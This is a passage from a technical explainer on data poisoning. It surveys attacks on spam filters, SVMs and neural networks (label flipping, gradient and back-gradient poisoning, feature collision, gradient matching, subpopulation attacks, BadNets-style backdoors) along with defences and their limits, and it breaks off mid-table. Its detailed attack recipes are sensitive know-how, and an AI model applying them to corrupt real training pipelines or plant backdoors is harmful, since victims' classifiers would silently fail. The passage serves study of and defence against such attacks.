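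For the focused attack, Nelson and colleagues picked 20 legitimate emails at random as targets and used a clean inbox of 5,000 messages. Since a real attacker would seldom know a target's whole text, they gave the attacker a fixed probability of guessing each word. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words, the attack changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets.

For this result, the paper reports using 300 attack emails, "16% of the original number of training emails". But 300 emails are 6% of a 5,000-message inbox, and 16% would be 800. Barreno repeats the sentence unchanged in his thesis, where the inbox holds 10,000 messages and 300 emails would be 3%. The most likely explanation is an error in the percentage, but the text doesn't confirm this. Either way, the focused attack in this experiment used several times the 1% that was enough for the dictionary attack. With 100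 attack emails, or 2%, and half the words guessed, it succeeded only 32% of the time.

The attack appeared much stronger in later runs. Nelson let the attacker know a fixed share of each target email's words, so the attacker's knowledge no longer varied by chance between emails, and used only targets with more than 100 tokens. With an inbox of 10,000 emails, half the target's words known and 101 attack emails, SpamBayes misclassified the target over 90% of the time. He considers this the more accurate test, but it leaves out short emails, so it is weaker evidence about an attacker who wants to block a two-line message.

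Partial knowledge is enough because the words the attacker guesses become much more suspicious, while the other words become only slightly less so. A word missing from the attack emails becomes less suspicious because the total number of spam emails rises while the number containing that word stays the same. The common word in the earlier example would drop only from 0.091 to 0.089 if the attacker left it out.

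An email may still reach the inbox after the attack changes its verdict. In the 2010 tests, with 1% contamination and 30% of the words guessed, SpamBayes marked 65% of the targeted emails "unsure" and only 5% as spam. A victim whose mail program leaves "unsure" messages in the inbox would still have seen most of the targeted emails. When the attacker guessed 90% of the words, SpamBayes marked 79% as spam. A contractor who wants a rival's bid sent to spam therefore needs to know much more about it than the 60% figure suggests.

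Both attacks use emails that the victim labels as spam. *Misleading learners* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2009) added a third, an integrity attack that gets spam into the inbox. The attacker sends emails that combine harmless text, such as newspaper articles, with the kind of headers that the later spam will carry. Unlike the other two attacks, this one depends on the victim getting the labels wrong. If the victim trains the filter on these emails as ham, it learns to treat those headers as a sign of legitimate mail. In the paper's tests, contamination of about 1% raised the share of the attacker's spam that escaped the spam label from about 10% to more than 80%.

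### Moving the thresholds

One defence that Nelson and colleagues tested leaves the poisoned emails in the training data and moves the filter's thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of ham, but it tends to raise those of spam as well. If every score rises and the order of the emails stays the same, the new thresholds could still separate the two classes.

The dynamic threshold defence trains a filter on half of the training set and uses it to score the other half. For any possible threshold $t$, it then computes

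$$g(t) = \frac{N_{S,<}(t)}{N_{S,<}(t) + N_{H,>}(t)}$$

where $N_{S,<}(t)$ is the number of spam emails that score below $t$ and $N_{H,>}(t)$ is the number of ham emails that score above it. These are the emails on the wrong side of the threshold, and $g(t)$ is the share of them that are spam. The defence places the lower threshold where $g$ is 0.05 and the upper one where $g$ is 0.95. A variant with a narrower "unsure" range uses 0.10 and 0.90.

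The filter no longer marked any ham as spam under the dictionary attack, and marked only a moderate amount "unsure". But it labelled almost all spam "unsure", even when the attack made up 1% of the inbox. The user keeps the legitimate mail but loses most of the benefit of the filter, which may be all a spammer wanted.

The researchers report results for this defence only against dictionary attacks. It does little against a focused attack, which moves one email up the spam ranking and leaves most others where they were. A threshold high enough to let the target through would also let through spam that scores lower.

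### Rejecting emails that do damage

The other defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each email before the filter trains on it. In the 2008 version, the defender

1. draws a small training set of 20 emails and a validation set of 50 emails from mail that the defender already has;
2. trains one filter on the 20 emails and another on the same 20 plus the email under test;
3. counts how many more mistakes the second filter makes on the validation set;
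4. repeats this with five random draws and rejects the email if the average damage is large.

The training set has to be small for the test to work, because one email among 10,000 would change too little to measure, while one among 20 has a visible effect.

Nelson and colleagues tried this on 120 ordinary spam emails and on seven kinds of dictionary email, with 15 repetitions of each kind. Every dictionary email reduced the number of correctly classified ham emails by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam email reduced it by more than 4.4. A cut-off between those values caught every dictionary email without flagging any ordinary spam.

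Barreno and colleagues ran a larger test in 2010, with training and validation sets of 100 emails each. They also replaced the fixed cut-off with one based on how much harm ordinary emails do, rejecting any email whose effect was more than three standard deviations below the median. RONI again rejected every dictionary email, but this time it also rejected 2.8% of harmless ham and 3.1% of ordinary spam. After training on the remaining emails, the filter recognised 95% of ham, down from 97%. It recognised 87% of spam, up from 80%, evidently because some genuine emails had been making it less accurate.

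RONI did far worse against focused attacks. It removed only 7% of the attack emails when the attacker had guessed 10% of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker had guessed them all. Most targets that the attack had reached before were still misclassified:

| Share of the target's words guessed | Targets still labelled ham, without RONI | Targets still labelled ham, with RONI |
|---|---|---|
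| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 6% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

RONI measures how much an email harms the classification of mail the defender already has. A dictionary email contains words from nearly every message, so its effect shows up in any validation set. A focused email harms a message that hasn't arrived yet, and the validation set may contain nothing similar. The more of the target's words a focused email includes, the more it overlaps with other mail, which probably explains why RONI caught more of the well-informed attacks. When the attacker knows every word, the attack emails for one target are nearly identical, so RONI would tend to reject either most of them or hardly any. That would fit the last row, where RONI removed a quarter of the attack emails and protected about a fifth of the targets.

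The defence also requires training several filters for every incoming email, which increased training time about a hundredfold in the unoptimised experiments of 2010. Barreno and colleagues warn that it could slow down learning from unpoisoned data. The first examples of a new kind of spam may resemble legitimate mail more than they resemble old spam, and RONI might reject them because of the errors they cause, even though the filter needs them to recognise the rest.

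## How does an attacker choose samples that lower overall accuracy?

The dictionary attack on SpamBayes was easy to design because SpamBayes scores each word separately. Designing an attack is harder for most learners because their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, all depend on the whole training set. The harm one poisoned sample does therefore depends on every other sample.

Researchers therefore treat the choice of poison as an optimisation problem. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, describe it as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader moves first and a follower makes the best possible reply. The attacker leads by choosing the poisoned set $S_p$. The victim follows by training on the clean set $S_c$ and the poison together:

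$$\max_{S_p} \; L(w^*; S_v) \quad \text{such that} \quad w^* \in \operatorname*{argmin}_{w} \; L(w;\, S_c \cup S_p)$$

Here $w$ stands for the parameters and $L(w; S)$ for the loss on a set $S$. The inner problem is the victim's ordinary training, and the outer problem is the attacker's. The attacker wants to maximise the loss on the victim's future inputs but rarely has them, so they use a validation set $S_v$ of clean samples from a similar source instead.

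### Predicting how the victim will retrain

The poison affects the validation loss $L(w^*; S_v)$ only by changing $w^*$, and the attacker has to retrain the model to find the new $w^*$. Trial and error is therefore very slow. A 28 by 28 greyscale image has 784 pixel values, so testing a nudge to each one would take 784 training runs to improve one poisoned image by one step.

Calculus offers a shortcut. At the end of training, the slope of the training loss is zero. If the attacker moves a poisoned input $x_p$ slightly, the parameters must shift so that the slope is zero again, and the size of that shift is

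$$\frac{\partial w^*}{\partial x_p} = -H^{-1}\, \frac{\partial^2 \ell(w^*; x_p, y_p)}{\partial w\, \partial x_p}$$

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters. The larger it is, the less the parameters move when one sample changes. For example, if the learner fits an average to 100 measurements and one poisoned value using squared loss, $H$ is $2 \times 101$. The mixed derivative of the loss with respect to the average and the poisoned value is $-2$, so moving the poisoned value by 1 moves the average by $2/(2 \times 101) = 1/101$. The attacker multiplies this shift by the slope of the validation loss to find which way to move the sample.

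The formula assumes that the victim trains until the loss reaches a minimum, and it requires inverting $H$. Both are reasonable for convex models, where every local minimum of the loss is a global minimum, but they become a problem for neural networks.

It also assumes that the attacker knows a lot. Biggio and Roli's *Wild Patterns* distinguishes perfect knowledge of the training data, features, learning algorithm and parameters from several kinds of limited knowledge. An attacker without the training data may collect similar data, and one who doesn't know the algorithm may craft the poison against a substitute model. The paper recommends testing with perfect knowledge because this puts an upper limit on the damage. That is only true if the attacker solves the optimisation problem well, and most of the methods below find approximate solutions.

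### Flipping labels

Label flipping is the simplest method, and random flips require no knowledge of the learner. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, tested random flips on 8,000 images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. With 20% of the labels flipped, the accuracy of logistic regression, a linear classifier, fell from 90% to 83%. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, fell only from 94.8% to 94.0%. They used a single random seed and 2,000 test images, so small differences mean little. On a similar set of clothing images, one linear classifier lost more accuracy with 10% of the labels flipped (6.6 points) than with 20% (6.0 points).

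They also compared random flips with a backdoor, using each attack to mislabel up to a fifth of the training images. For the backdoor, they stamped a white 3-by-3-pixel square on some training images and relabelled those images as class 0. The models then classified between 97% and 100% of test images with the square as class 0, while clean accuracy fell by less than one point in 16 of 18 tests. The backdoor probably reduced clean accuracy less than random flips did because the square lets a model fit the false labels without getting ordinary images wrong, whereas nothing distinguishes an image with a randomly flipped label from similar images with correct labels.

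An attacker who knows the learner can look for the most harmful labels to flip, but there are far too many combinations to test them all. Flipping 5 labels out of 100 can be done in about 75 million ways, and each would need its own training run. In *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022) note that the problem is NP-hard, so they look for approximate solutions.

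A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, with a boundary that leaves as wide a margin as possible. It computes a score $f(x)$, whose sign gives the predicted class, and trains with the hinge loss, $\max(0,\, 1 - y f(x))$. A sample well inside its own class has zero loss and no influence on the boundary, which depends only on the remaining samples, called support vectors. If an attacker flips the label of a sample that scores 3, its loss rises from 0 to 4 and it begins to influence the boundary. For this reason, an early attack on SVMs by Biggio, Nelson and Laskov in 2011 flipped the labels of samples that were not support vectors. According to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), the attack worked even against learners whose training was meant to be robust.

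Alfa, one of the methods that Xiao and colleagues describe, looks for flipped labels that the original classifier fits badly and another classifier fits well. It alternates between two easier problems. It first trains a new SVM on the data with the current flips, then holds that SVM fixed and picks the flips, within the budget, that most favour it over the original classifier. It repeats these steps until the flips stop changing. The chosen flips work together, whereas random flips tend to pull the boundary in different directions. Xiao and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the learner and the whole training set, and they leave attackers with less knowledge to future work.

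### Moving a sample uphill

Flipping limits the attacker to inputs that already exist. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, also changed the input itself. Their attack

1. copies a training sample from one class and gives it the other class's label;
2. trains the SVM on the clean data plus this sample;
3. computes the direction in which moving the sample raises the validation loss fastest;
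4. moves the sample a small step that way and updates the SVM;
5. repeats the last two steps until the loss stops rising noticeably.

The attacker must take small gradient steps because the gradient formula for an SVM holds only while the same samples remain support vectors. The attacker must also know the learning algorithm and the training data, though Biggio and colleagues suggest that a substitute dataset from the same source could replace the training data.

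In a test with two-dimensional data and a linear SVM, the attack moved the poisoned sample to the corner of the allowed region. A misclassified sample influences each parameter of a linear classifier in proportion to the matching feature, so extreme features give it more influence. Without a limit on the features, the attack could increase the validation loss without limit. With a radial kernel, which treats samples as less similar the farther apart they are, the attack instead found an effective position inside the region.

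Biggio and colleagues trained linear SVMs on 100 images of digits to tell apart 7 and 1, 9 and 8, or 4 and 0. A single poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The attack copied a digit, gave it the wrong label, and blurred it to look more like the digit on the label. For example, the foot of a 7 labelled "1" straightened, and a 4 labelled "0" gained a faint ring.

The large drops in accuracy from one poisoned image in a hundred come from what Biggio and colleagues call "exemplary runs". They also averaged over many random training sets and found that the results varied widely. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), which covers the same attack, reports that in the averaged experiment, poison had to make up at least 4–6% of the training data to reach an error rate of 15–20%. The training sets were also very small. When Lu and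 colleagues repeated the attack on larger sets of 1s and 7s, always adding poison equal to 3% of the clean data, it became less effective as the sets grew.

Biggio and colleagues also point out that the attacker has to get the wrong label into the training set, which may be impossible if trustworthy people do the labelling.

### Running training backwards

Applying the same formula to a neural network takes a great deal of computation and memory. A neural network passes its input through layers of units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed function to it. The weights are the parameters. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack on a convolutional network, a type that scans an image for local patterns, with more than 450,000 parameters.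 Its Hessian would have about 200 billion entries, or some 800 gigabytes at four bytes each, and the time needed to invert a matrix grows with the cube of its width. Some methods can avoid storing the whole matrix, but the formula still requires a model trained all the way to a minimum, and developers often stop training a network well before that point.

Back-gradient optimisation differentiates the training process instead of its end point. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, lowers the training loss by adjusting the parameters in small steps. The attacker runs a limited number of these steps, between 60 and 200 in most of the experiments, then works back from the last to the first, adding up how much the poisoned sample influenced each one. Storing the parameters at every step would take too much memory, so the method recovers them by undoing each step on the way back.

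Muñoz-González and colleagues first tested the attack on spam filters trained on only 100 emails. Poisoning 15% of the training data raised the error rates of two linear classifiers to as much as 30%, and that of a small neural network to 25%. On 1,000 handwritten digits, poisoning slightly under 6% of the data nearly doubled the error rate of logistic regression and did much more damage than randomly flipping labels.

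Muñoz-González and colleagues trained a convolutional network on 1,000 images of the digits 1, 5 and 6 and added 10 poisoned ones, which raised its error rate only slightly. Under the same conditions, the attack raised the error rate of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%, while random label flips raised it only to 2.1%. The attack visibly altered the images used against logistic regression but left those used against the network almost identical to the originals. The network may have been harder to poison, or the search for poisoned images may have stopped at a poor solution. The researchers lean towards the first explanation but say that a proper study is still needed.

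In the spam and malware tests, poison made for one linear classifier worked about as well on the other and did less damage to the small neural network. Poison made for the neural network had much less effect on the linear classifiers. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's algorithm may therefore do better to craft the poison against a simple model, at least if the victim may be using one too.

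### Choosing a bad model first

Gradient attacks improve the poison step by step and can get stuck where every small change makes it worse. One way around this is to decide first what the victim's model should become and then look for data that leads there. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, take a target model $w_{\text{bad}}$ as given and build the poison one sample at a time. At each round, they train a model $w_t$ on the clean data and the poison so far, and then add the sample

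$$(x^*, y^*) = \operatorname*{argmax}_{(x,y)} \; \ell(w_t; x, y) - \ell(w_{\text{bad}}; x, y)$$

The current model fits this sample badly and the target model fits it well, so training on it pulls the current model towards the target. For a linear SVM, the difference between the two models' hinge losses is piecewise linear, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of one of the pieces. If the features have fixed limits, as pixels do, some sample that reaches this maximum has all but at most two features at their own minimum or maximum. A poisoned digit would then consist almost entirely of pure black and pure white pixels, far from any natural image.

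Suya and colleagues get a target model using a heuristic from Koh, Steinhardt and Liang. As Lu and colleagues describe it, the heuristic trains a model on data with flipped labels. The attacker can flip far more labels than the poisoning budget allows, because this data never reaches the victim.

For convex losses with suitable regularisation, Suya and colleagues prove that the victim's model approaches the target. After $T$ poisoned samples, the largest remaining difference in loss on any single sample is at most

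$$\frac{L(w_{\text{bad}}; S_c) - L(w_{\text{clean}}; S_c) + \alpha(T)}{\gamma T}$$

where $w_{\text{clean}}$ is the model the victim would have learned without poison, $\gamma$ is a constant that depends on the task and the target, and $\alpha(T)$ grows only as fast as the logarithm of $T$. More poison brings the victim closer to the target. A target that does fairly well on the clean training data is also easier to reach, so a good target should make as many errors on new data as possible for a small increase in training loss.

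They also calculate a minimum number of added samples that any attacker would need to produce a given model. In one experiment, an SVM trained on 13,007 images of the digits 1 and 7 was 98.9% accurate. The attack lowered this to 94.6% with 1,737 poisoned samples, equal to 13% of the clean data, and no attack could have produced the same model with fewer than 874. On 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, 169 samples, or 9%, lowered accuracy from 98.5% to 71.7%. The minimum applies only to that model, and an equally inaccurate one might have required fewer samples.

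The procedure is the same whatever the target model does. The researchers turned it into a subpopulation attack by choosing a target model that misclassifies only one group. They added 1,630 samples to 15,682 census records, and the accuracy of logistic regression on one group of low earners fell from 100% to 0.5%. In all these experiments, the attacker knew the training data and process and could add samples with any features and labels. The proof doesn't extend to neural networks, but a later attack called Gradient Canceling also aims at target models and works on neural networks.

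### Training a network to produce poison

Lu and colleagues went back to the nested problem and attacked neural networks directly. Earlier methods mostly optimised one poisoned sample at a time, which is very slow when poisoning 3% of a dataset requires more than a thousand samples. Their method trains a second neural network, called a generator, to turn clean, labelled images into poisoned ones. The attacker adjusts the generator's parameters instead of individual pixels, so a larger budget doesn't increase the running time.

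The two networks train in alternation. The copy of the victim's model takes 20 ordinary gradient descent steps on its training loss. The generator then takes one gradient ascent step on the validation loss, using the total gradient, which includes the effect of the victim's retraining. The method is therefore called Total Gradient Descent Ascent (TGDA). It still uses the inverse Hessian in principle, but it computes the product it needs iteratively, without building the matrix.

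The attacker has to take the victim's retraining into account. When Lu and colleagues left out the victim's steps, the poison lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by only 0.05 percentage points, compared with 2.79 for the full method. Another shortcut is to maximise the loss on the training data and the poison together, which removes the nested optimisation. This also failed against neural networks, because a high loss on the poison does not increase the errors on clean data.

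With poison equal to 3% of the clean data, the attacks lowered accuracy on the full MNIST dataset by these amounts:

| Victim | Accuracy without attack | Label flips | Back-gradient | TGDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.35% | 1.52 points | 2.53 points | 2.79 points |
| Three-layer network | 98.04% | 0.05 points | 0.37 points | 1.50 points |
| Small convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.01 points | 0.09 points | 1.11 points |

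Back-gradient optimisation took 2,153 hours, or about 90 days, for the convolutional network, while TGDA took 75 hours. When Lu and colleagues added one mislabelled image for every clean one, the two networks lost at most 0.1 points of accuracy. They flipped the labels by a fixed rule, though, so well-chosen flips might lower accuracy more.

The damage was greater on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. A small convolutional network lost 4.29 points of accuracy, and ResNet-18, a much deeper one, lost 5.54, falling from 94.95% to 89.41%. Although losses ranged only from one to six points, the error rate doubled for ResNet-18 and for the convolutional network on MNIST. Lu and colleagues still want a small share of poison to lower accuracy by far more than the share itself, as happens with simpler learners.

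TGDA requires the training data, the type of model and the training procedure, but not the test data. The poisoned images keep their original labels. Those made for neural networks look very similar to clean images, so the attack is clean-label, whereas those made for logistic regression are visibly distorted. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's model can use a substitute, but the damage depends on which one. Poison made for logistic regression lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.27 points. Poison made for the convolutional network lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 3.22 points, more than the poison made for logistic regression did. The search against logistic regression had evidently not found the worst possible poison, so these figures are a lower bound on the damage an attacker can do.

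### Changing only the order

Neural networks usually train on a few samples at a time, so the final parameters depend on the order in which the samples arrive. In 2021, Shumailov and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls this order can disrupt training without changing any samples. *Let the Neurons Die* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tried to use the order to exploit a weakness of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero whenever their weighted sum is negative. If a unit's sum is negative for every training sample, training stops updating its weights and the unit may never recover.

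The attacker builds a sequence of training images one at a time. At each step, the attacker tests every image left in the pool and adds the one that gives the lowest total weight in a chosen layer after training on the whole sequence. Picking 100 images from a pool of 5,000 this way takes about 495,000 short training runs. The attacker needs full knowledge of the model and control over the training pipeline, as an insider or a compromised training service might have.

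Placing these 100 images ahead of the other 59,900 lowered accuracy on MNIST from 95.93% to 95.04% after five passes through the data. This is weak evidence, because Li and colleagues ran each condition only once. Any reshuffling changes accuracy a little, and they didn't measure by how much. The effect also didn't grow steadily with the number of images reordered, since reordering 20 lowered accuracy by 0.54 points and reordering 50 lowered it by 0.26. A victim who shuffles the data before training would undo the attack.

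Li and colleagues got much larger drops by adding samples. They put a copy of the network into a damaged state and generated images whose training gradients matched those of real digits in that state. They added 200 of these images, equal to 0.33% of the clean data and all labeled as the same digit, to the shuffled training set of a fresh network. For most choices of digit, accuracy after five passes was about 86–88%, compared with 96% without poison.

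If this result held up, it would be far more damage per sample than TGDA achieved, but there are two reasons for caution. First, the poison may delay learning rather than prevent it. Some of the poisoned networks recovered within the five passes of this experiment, including those that received 2,000 poisoned images spread over all ten digits, whereas Lu and colleagues trained their victims for 100 passes. Second, a network that failed to learn just one digit would lose about this much accuracy, because each digit makes up about a tenth of the test set. Li and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so we can't tell whether the damage was general or fell mostly on a single class.

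## How does an attacker choose samples that make one chosen prediction fail?

The attacks on overall accuracy look for poison that raises the loss on a whole validation set. A targeted attacker cares about one input, the target $x_t$, and usually wants the model to give it a particular wrong label, $y_{\text{adv}}$. The victim's half of the nested problem stays the same, but the attacker's half becomes

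$$\min_{S_p} \; \ell(w^*; x_t, y_{\text{adv}}) \quad \text{such that} \quad w^* \in \operatorname*{argmin}_{w} \; L(w;\, S_c \cup S_p)$$

The attacker now minimises, because a low loss on the wrong label means that the model gives that label with confidence.

Keeping every other prediction correct also helps the attacker avoid detection. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) note that an attacker who wants a spam filter to block one email would alert the victim by making the filter useless for other emails.

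The simplest method is to add the target itself to the training set with the wrong label. A large neural network can fit almost any training data, so it would learn the false label too. But this requires control over the labels, so most of the methods below try to get the same effect with clean-label poison.

### Tracing one prediction back to one sample

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, asked how much a single training sample affects a single prediction. Retraining the model without each sample in turn would answer this, but far too slowly. They used an approximation from statistics instead. If a training sample $z$ gets slightly more weight, the loss on the target $z_t$ changes at the rate

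$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_t) = -\,\nabla_w \ell(w^*; z_t)^{\top} \; H^{-1} \; \nabla_w \ell(w^*; z)$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- $\nabla_w \ell(w^*; z)$ is the gradient of the loss on the training sample, which gives the direction and strength of its pull on the parameters.
- $H$ is again the Hessian, here of the average training loss. Multiplying by $-H^{-1}$ turns the pull into a movement.
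- $\nabla_w \ell(w^*; z_t)$ is the gradient of the loss on the target, which converts that movement into a change in the target's loss.

A positive result means that extra weight on $z$ increases the target's loss. Adding a sample to $n$ others amounts to giving it a weight of $1/n$. For example, suppose 100 measurements have a mean of 10 and an attacker adds a value of 1,000. The part of the formula that predicts the change in the mean gives $990/100 = 9.9$, and the actual change is 9.8.

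To craft poison, the attacker needs to know how changing a training sample's pixels would change the loss on the target. Differentiating once more, this time with respect to the pixels, gives that. Koh and Liang point out that the result is mathematically equivalent to the gradient attack that Biggio and colleagues used on support vector machines. Koh and Liang's attack moves each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the target's loss, retrains the model and repeats this 100 times.

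They tried it on Inception v3, an image network that others had already trained on a large collection of photographs. They froze every layer except the last and retrained that one to tell dogs from fish, a form of transfer learning, which is a common way to build a classifier from little data. The training set held 1,800 images, and the clean model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. They attacked each of those 591 predictions separately and could flip 57% of them by altering one training image, 77% by altering two, and all but one by altering ten. The results cover only the targets, so they don't show what happened to clean accuracy.

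One altered image could also affect several targets. Koh and Liang collected 30 photographs of the same dog and flipped the prediction on 16 of them by changing one training image. That image showed both a dog and a fish, and the model was less sure of it than of any other training image. Ambiguous samples have a high loss, which gives them a strong influence on the trained model.

The altered images looked unchanged, and their pixels differed from the originals by less than 1% of the typical distance between an image and the centre of its class. In the network's last internal layer, however, they had moved by about that typical distance.

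### Placing a sample next to the target

Shafahi and colleagues aimed at this internal layer directly. Let $f(x)$ be the list of numbers that the layer before the output computes for an image $x$. The attacker picks a base image $b$ from the class that the target should end up in and looks for a poisoned image

$$p = \operatorname*{argmin}_{x} \; \lVert f(x) - f(x_t) \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert x - b \rVert^2$$

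The first term pulls the poison towards the target in the network's internal representation. The second keeps the poison's pixels close to the base image, so that a human would still give it the base label. $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. Shafahi and colleagues call this a feature collision. To fit the poisoned image, the last layer has to move its boundary so that the image falls on the base label's side, and the target is so close to the image that it usually ends up on that side too.

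On the same dog-and-fish task, adding one poisoned image to 1,800 clean ones succeeded in all 1,099 attacks, each on a different target. Accuracy on clean images was 99.5% before poisoning and fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, and by at most 0.4. But the task unusually favoured the attacker, because the last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 images to fit, so it could fit any set of labels as long as no image appeared twice. Shafahi and colleagues say that transfer learning won't generally allow a 100% success rate.

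A single poisoned image stopped working when the attackers trained every layer of a small network on CIFAR-10. The early layers adjusted until the network again represented the poisoned frog like other frogs, while it still represented the target airplane like other airplanes. To keep the two representations close, the attackers blended a faint copy of the target into each base image, at up to 30% opacity, and used 50 poisons made from different base images, about 0.1% of the training set. The attack then succeeded on 53% of randomly chosen airplanes, and on 70% of the 50 airplanes that the clean network was least sure about. Although every layer was trained, the network started from trained weights and trained for only ten more passes over the data.

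Feature collision also requires access to the victim's network, or at least to one with a similar internal representation. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes an attack, convex polytope, meant to relax this requirement by crafting the poisons against several networks at once. The attack surrounds the target's representation with those of the poisons, so that it is a weighted average of them. A later variant, bullseye polytope, also surrounds the target.

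### Imitating the gradient of a wrong label

A network trained from random weights has no fixed internal representation for an attacker to aim at. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) starts from the attack that the clean-label rule forbids, which is adding the target to the training data with the wrong label. That sample would work because its gradient pushes the parameters towards the wrong answer at every training step. Other images can produce nearly the same gradient.

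The attacker takes $P$ training images that already have the label $y_{\text{adv}}$ and adds a small change $\Delta_i$ to each. The changes should minimise

$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta) = 1 - \cos\!\Big(\nabla_w \ell(w; x_t, y_{\text{adv}}), \; \sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_w \ell(w; x_i + \Delta_i, y_i)\Big)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way, so $\mathcal{B}$ is then 0. The attacker

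1. trains or downloads one clean network and keeps its parameters $w$ fixed;
2. starts from random changes within a pixel limit;
3. adjusts them over 250 steps to lower $\mathcal{B}$;
4. repeats this from eight random starts and keeps the best set.

Geiping and colleagues prove that if the victim's training gradient stays aligned with the target's false-label gradient, small enough training steps will also lower the target's loss on the wrong label. This condition may not hold, because the attacker aligns the gradients at one set of parameters, while the victim's parameters change throughout training. In their measurements, however, the alignment did persist during training, as its average stayed positive on poisoned data and turned negative on clean data.

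In the main CIFAR-10 test, the attacker altered 500 of the 50,000 training images (1%), changing each colour value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch gave the target the chosen wrong label 90% of the time. In a matching comparison, clean accuracy was 92.2% without the poison and 92.1% with it. Under the same limits, the success rate fell to 65% with two targets and 36% with four.

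Developers usually train on randomly shifted and mirrored copies of their images, a practice called data augmentation. When the victim did this, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 32.5%. It rose to 91% when the attacker applied similar random changes while crafting the poison.

The attack also took little enough computation to use on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. Altering 0.05% of the images by at most 8 levels succeeded 80% of the time, though with only ten targets. Crafting the poison took less than four hours on a graphics processor, and Geiping and colleagues estimate that an earlier method would have needed over 500 days. They also uploaded a poisoned dataset to Google's Cloud AutoML, which trains a model whose design the customer can't see. With 0.1% of the images poisoned and changes of up to 32 levels, the model ranked the wrong label first in one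 run out of five and in its top five in all of them.

### Making a whole group fail

Each of these attacks targets images the attacker already has. An attacker who wants a model to fail on a type of person or object needs it to fail on examples that don't exist yet. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) measure success by target damage, which is the rise in the error rate on new members of the group, and collateral damage, which is the rise on everything else.

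In one attack, the attacker has no access to the training set but can collect similar data and train a comparable model. The attacker piceither a group with known features, such as a certain age and education, or one of 100 clusters found in that model's last internal layer. The attacker then adds samples from that group or cluster to the training set, all with the same wrong label.

Clusters usually worked better than hand-picked features, and clusters from later layers worked better than those from raw pixels. If the model already treats a group as distinct, it can learn a false rule for that group without changing its other predictions. The table gives averages for the five worst-hit clusters, with about as many added samples as the group had members:

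| Data and learner | Samples added | Target damage | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs, large network | about 180 to 25,000 (0.7%) | 61.6 points | 1.3 points |
| Portraits labelled by gender, large network | about 38 to 7,000 (0.5%) | 38.5 points | 2.9 points |
| Census records labelled by income, small network | about 45 | 34.3 points | 1.4 points |

These clusters were chosen from up to 100 because they suffered the most damage, and each may have only a few dozen test samples, so some of the apparent damage is luck. An attacker who must hit one particular group should expect to do less damage. In the census data, adding twice as many poisoned samples as the group had members lowered accuracy for Black women with a high school education from 91.4% to 76.7%.

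Jagielski and colleagues improved the poison for portraits with gradient methods, at least against a small model, but used plain label flipping for the census records. Gradient methods change features by small amounts, which makes little sense for a categorical column such as marital status.

Targeting a cluster of images also helps an attacker who only wants particular images misclassified. With 30 targets from one cluster, gradient matching flipped the predictions for 13.4% of them on average, compared with 7.2% for 30 random targets from the same class.

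### Attacks that come with a trigger

A backdoor attacker doesn't need to know the target input in advance, but has to alter it later by adding a trigger. The trigger is often a small patch, such as the white square that Khan and Abusaqer stamped on their images. The model learns to link the patch with the false label on those images, so the attacker can then add the patch to any input to get that label. This makes a backdoor far more flexible than a feature collision, but it can't be used to block a competitor's email because the attacker can't edit that email.

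In *BadNets* (2017), the attacker trains traffic-sign detectors on the victim's behalf. The detectors classified more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when the signs carried a trigger, such as a yellow square or a picture of a bomb. Their average accuracy on clean images was comparable to that of an honestly trained detector. Some units in the last convolutional layer had specialised in detecting the trigger.

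Those training images carried false labels, but clean-label backdoors use correctly labelled images. One version distorts images of the attacker's desired class until they are hard to recognise, then adds the patch, so the network has to use the patch to label them correctly. Another hides the trigger during training by using ordinary-looking images whose internal representations closely match those of images with the trigger.

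### How much depended on the test settings

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, argued that many of these success rates came from favourable and sometimes unrealistic conditions. They first recreated the original tests of four attacks, using random targets and 100 trials each, and then changed one condition at a time:

| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
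|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original test | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Standard optimiser, normalisation and augmentation | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| Pixel changes of at most 8 levels | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% | 80% | 18% |
| Pre-training on a separate dataset | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |

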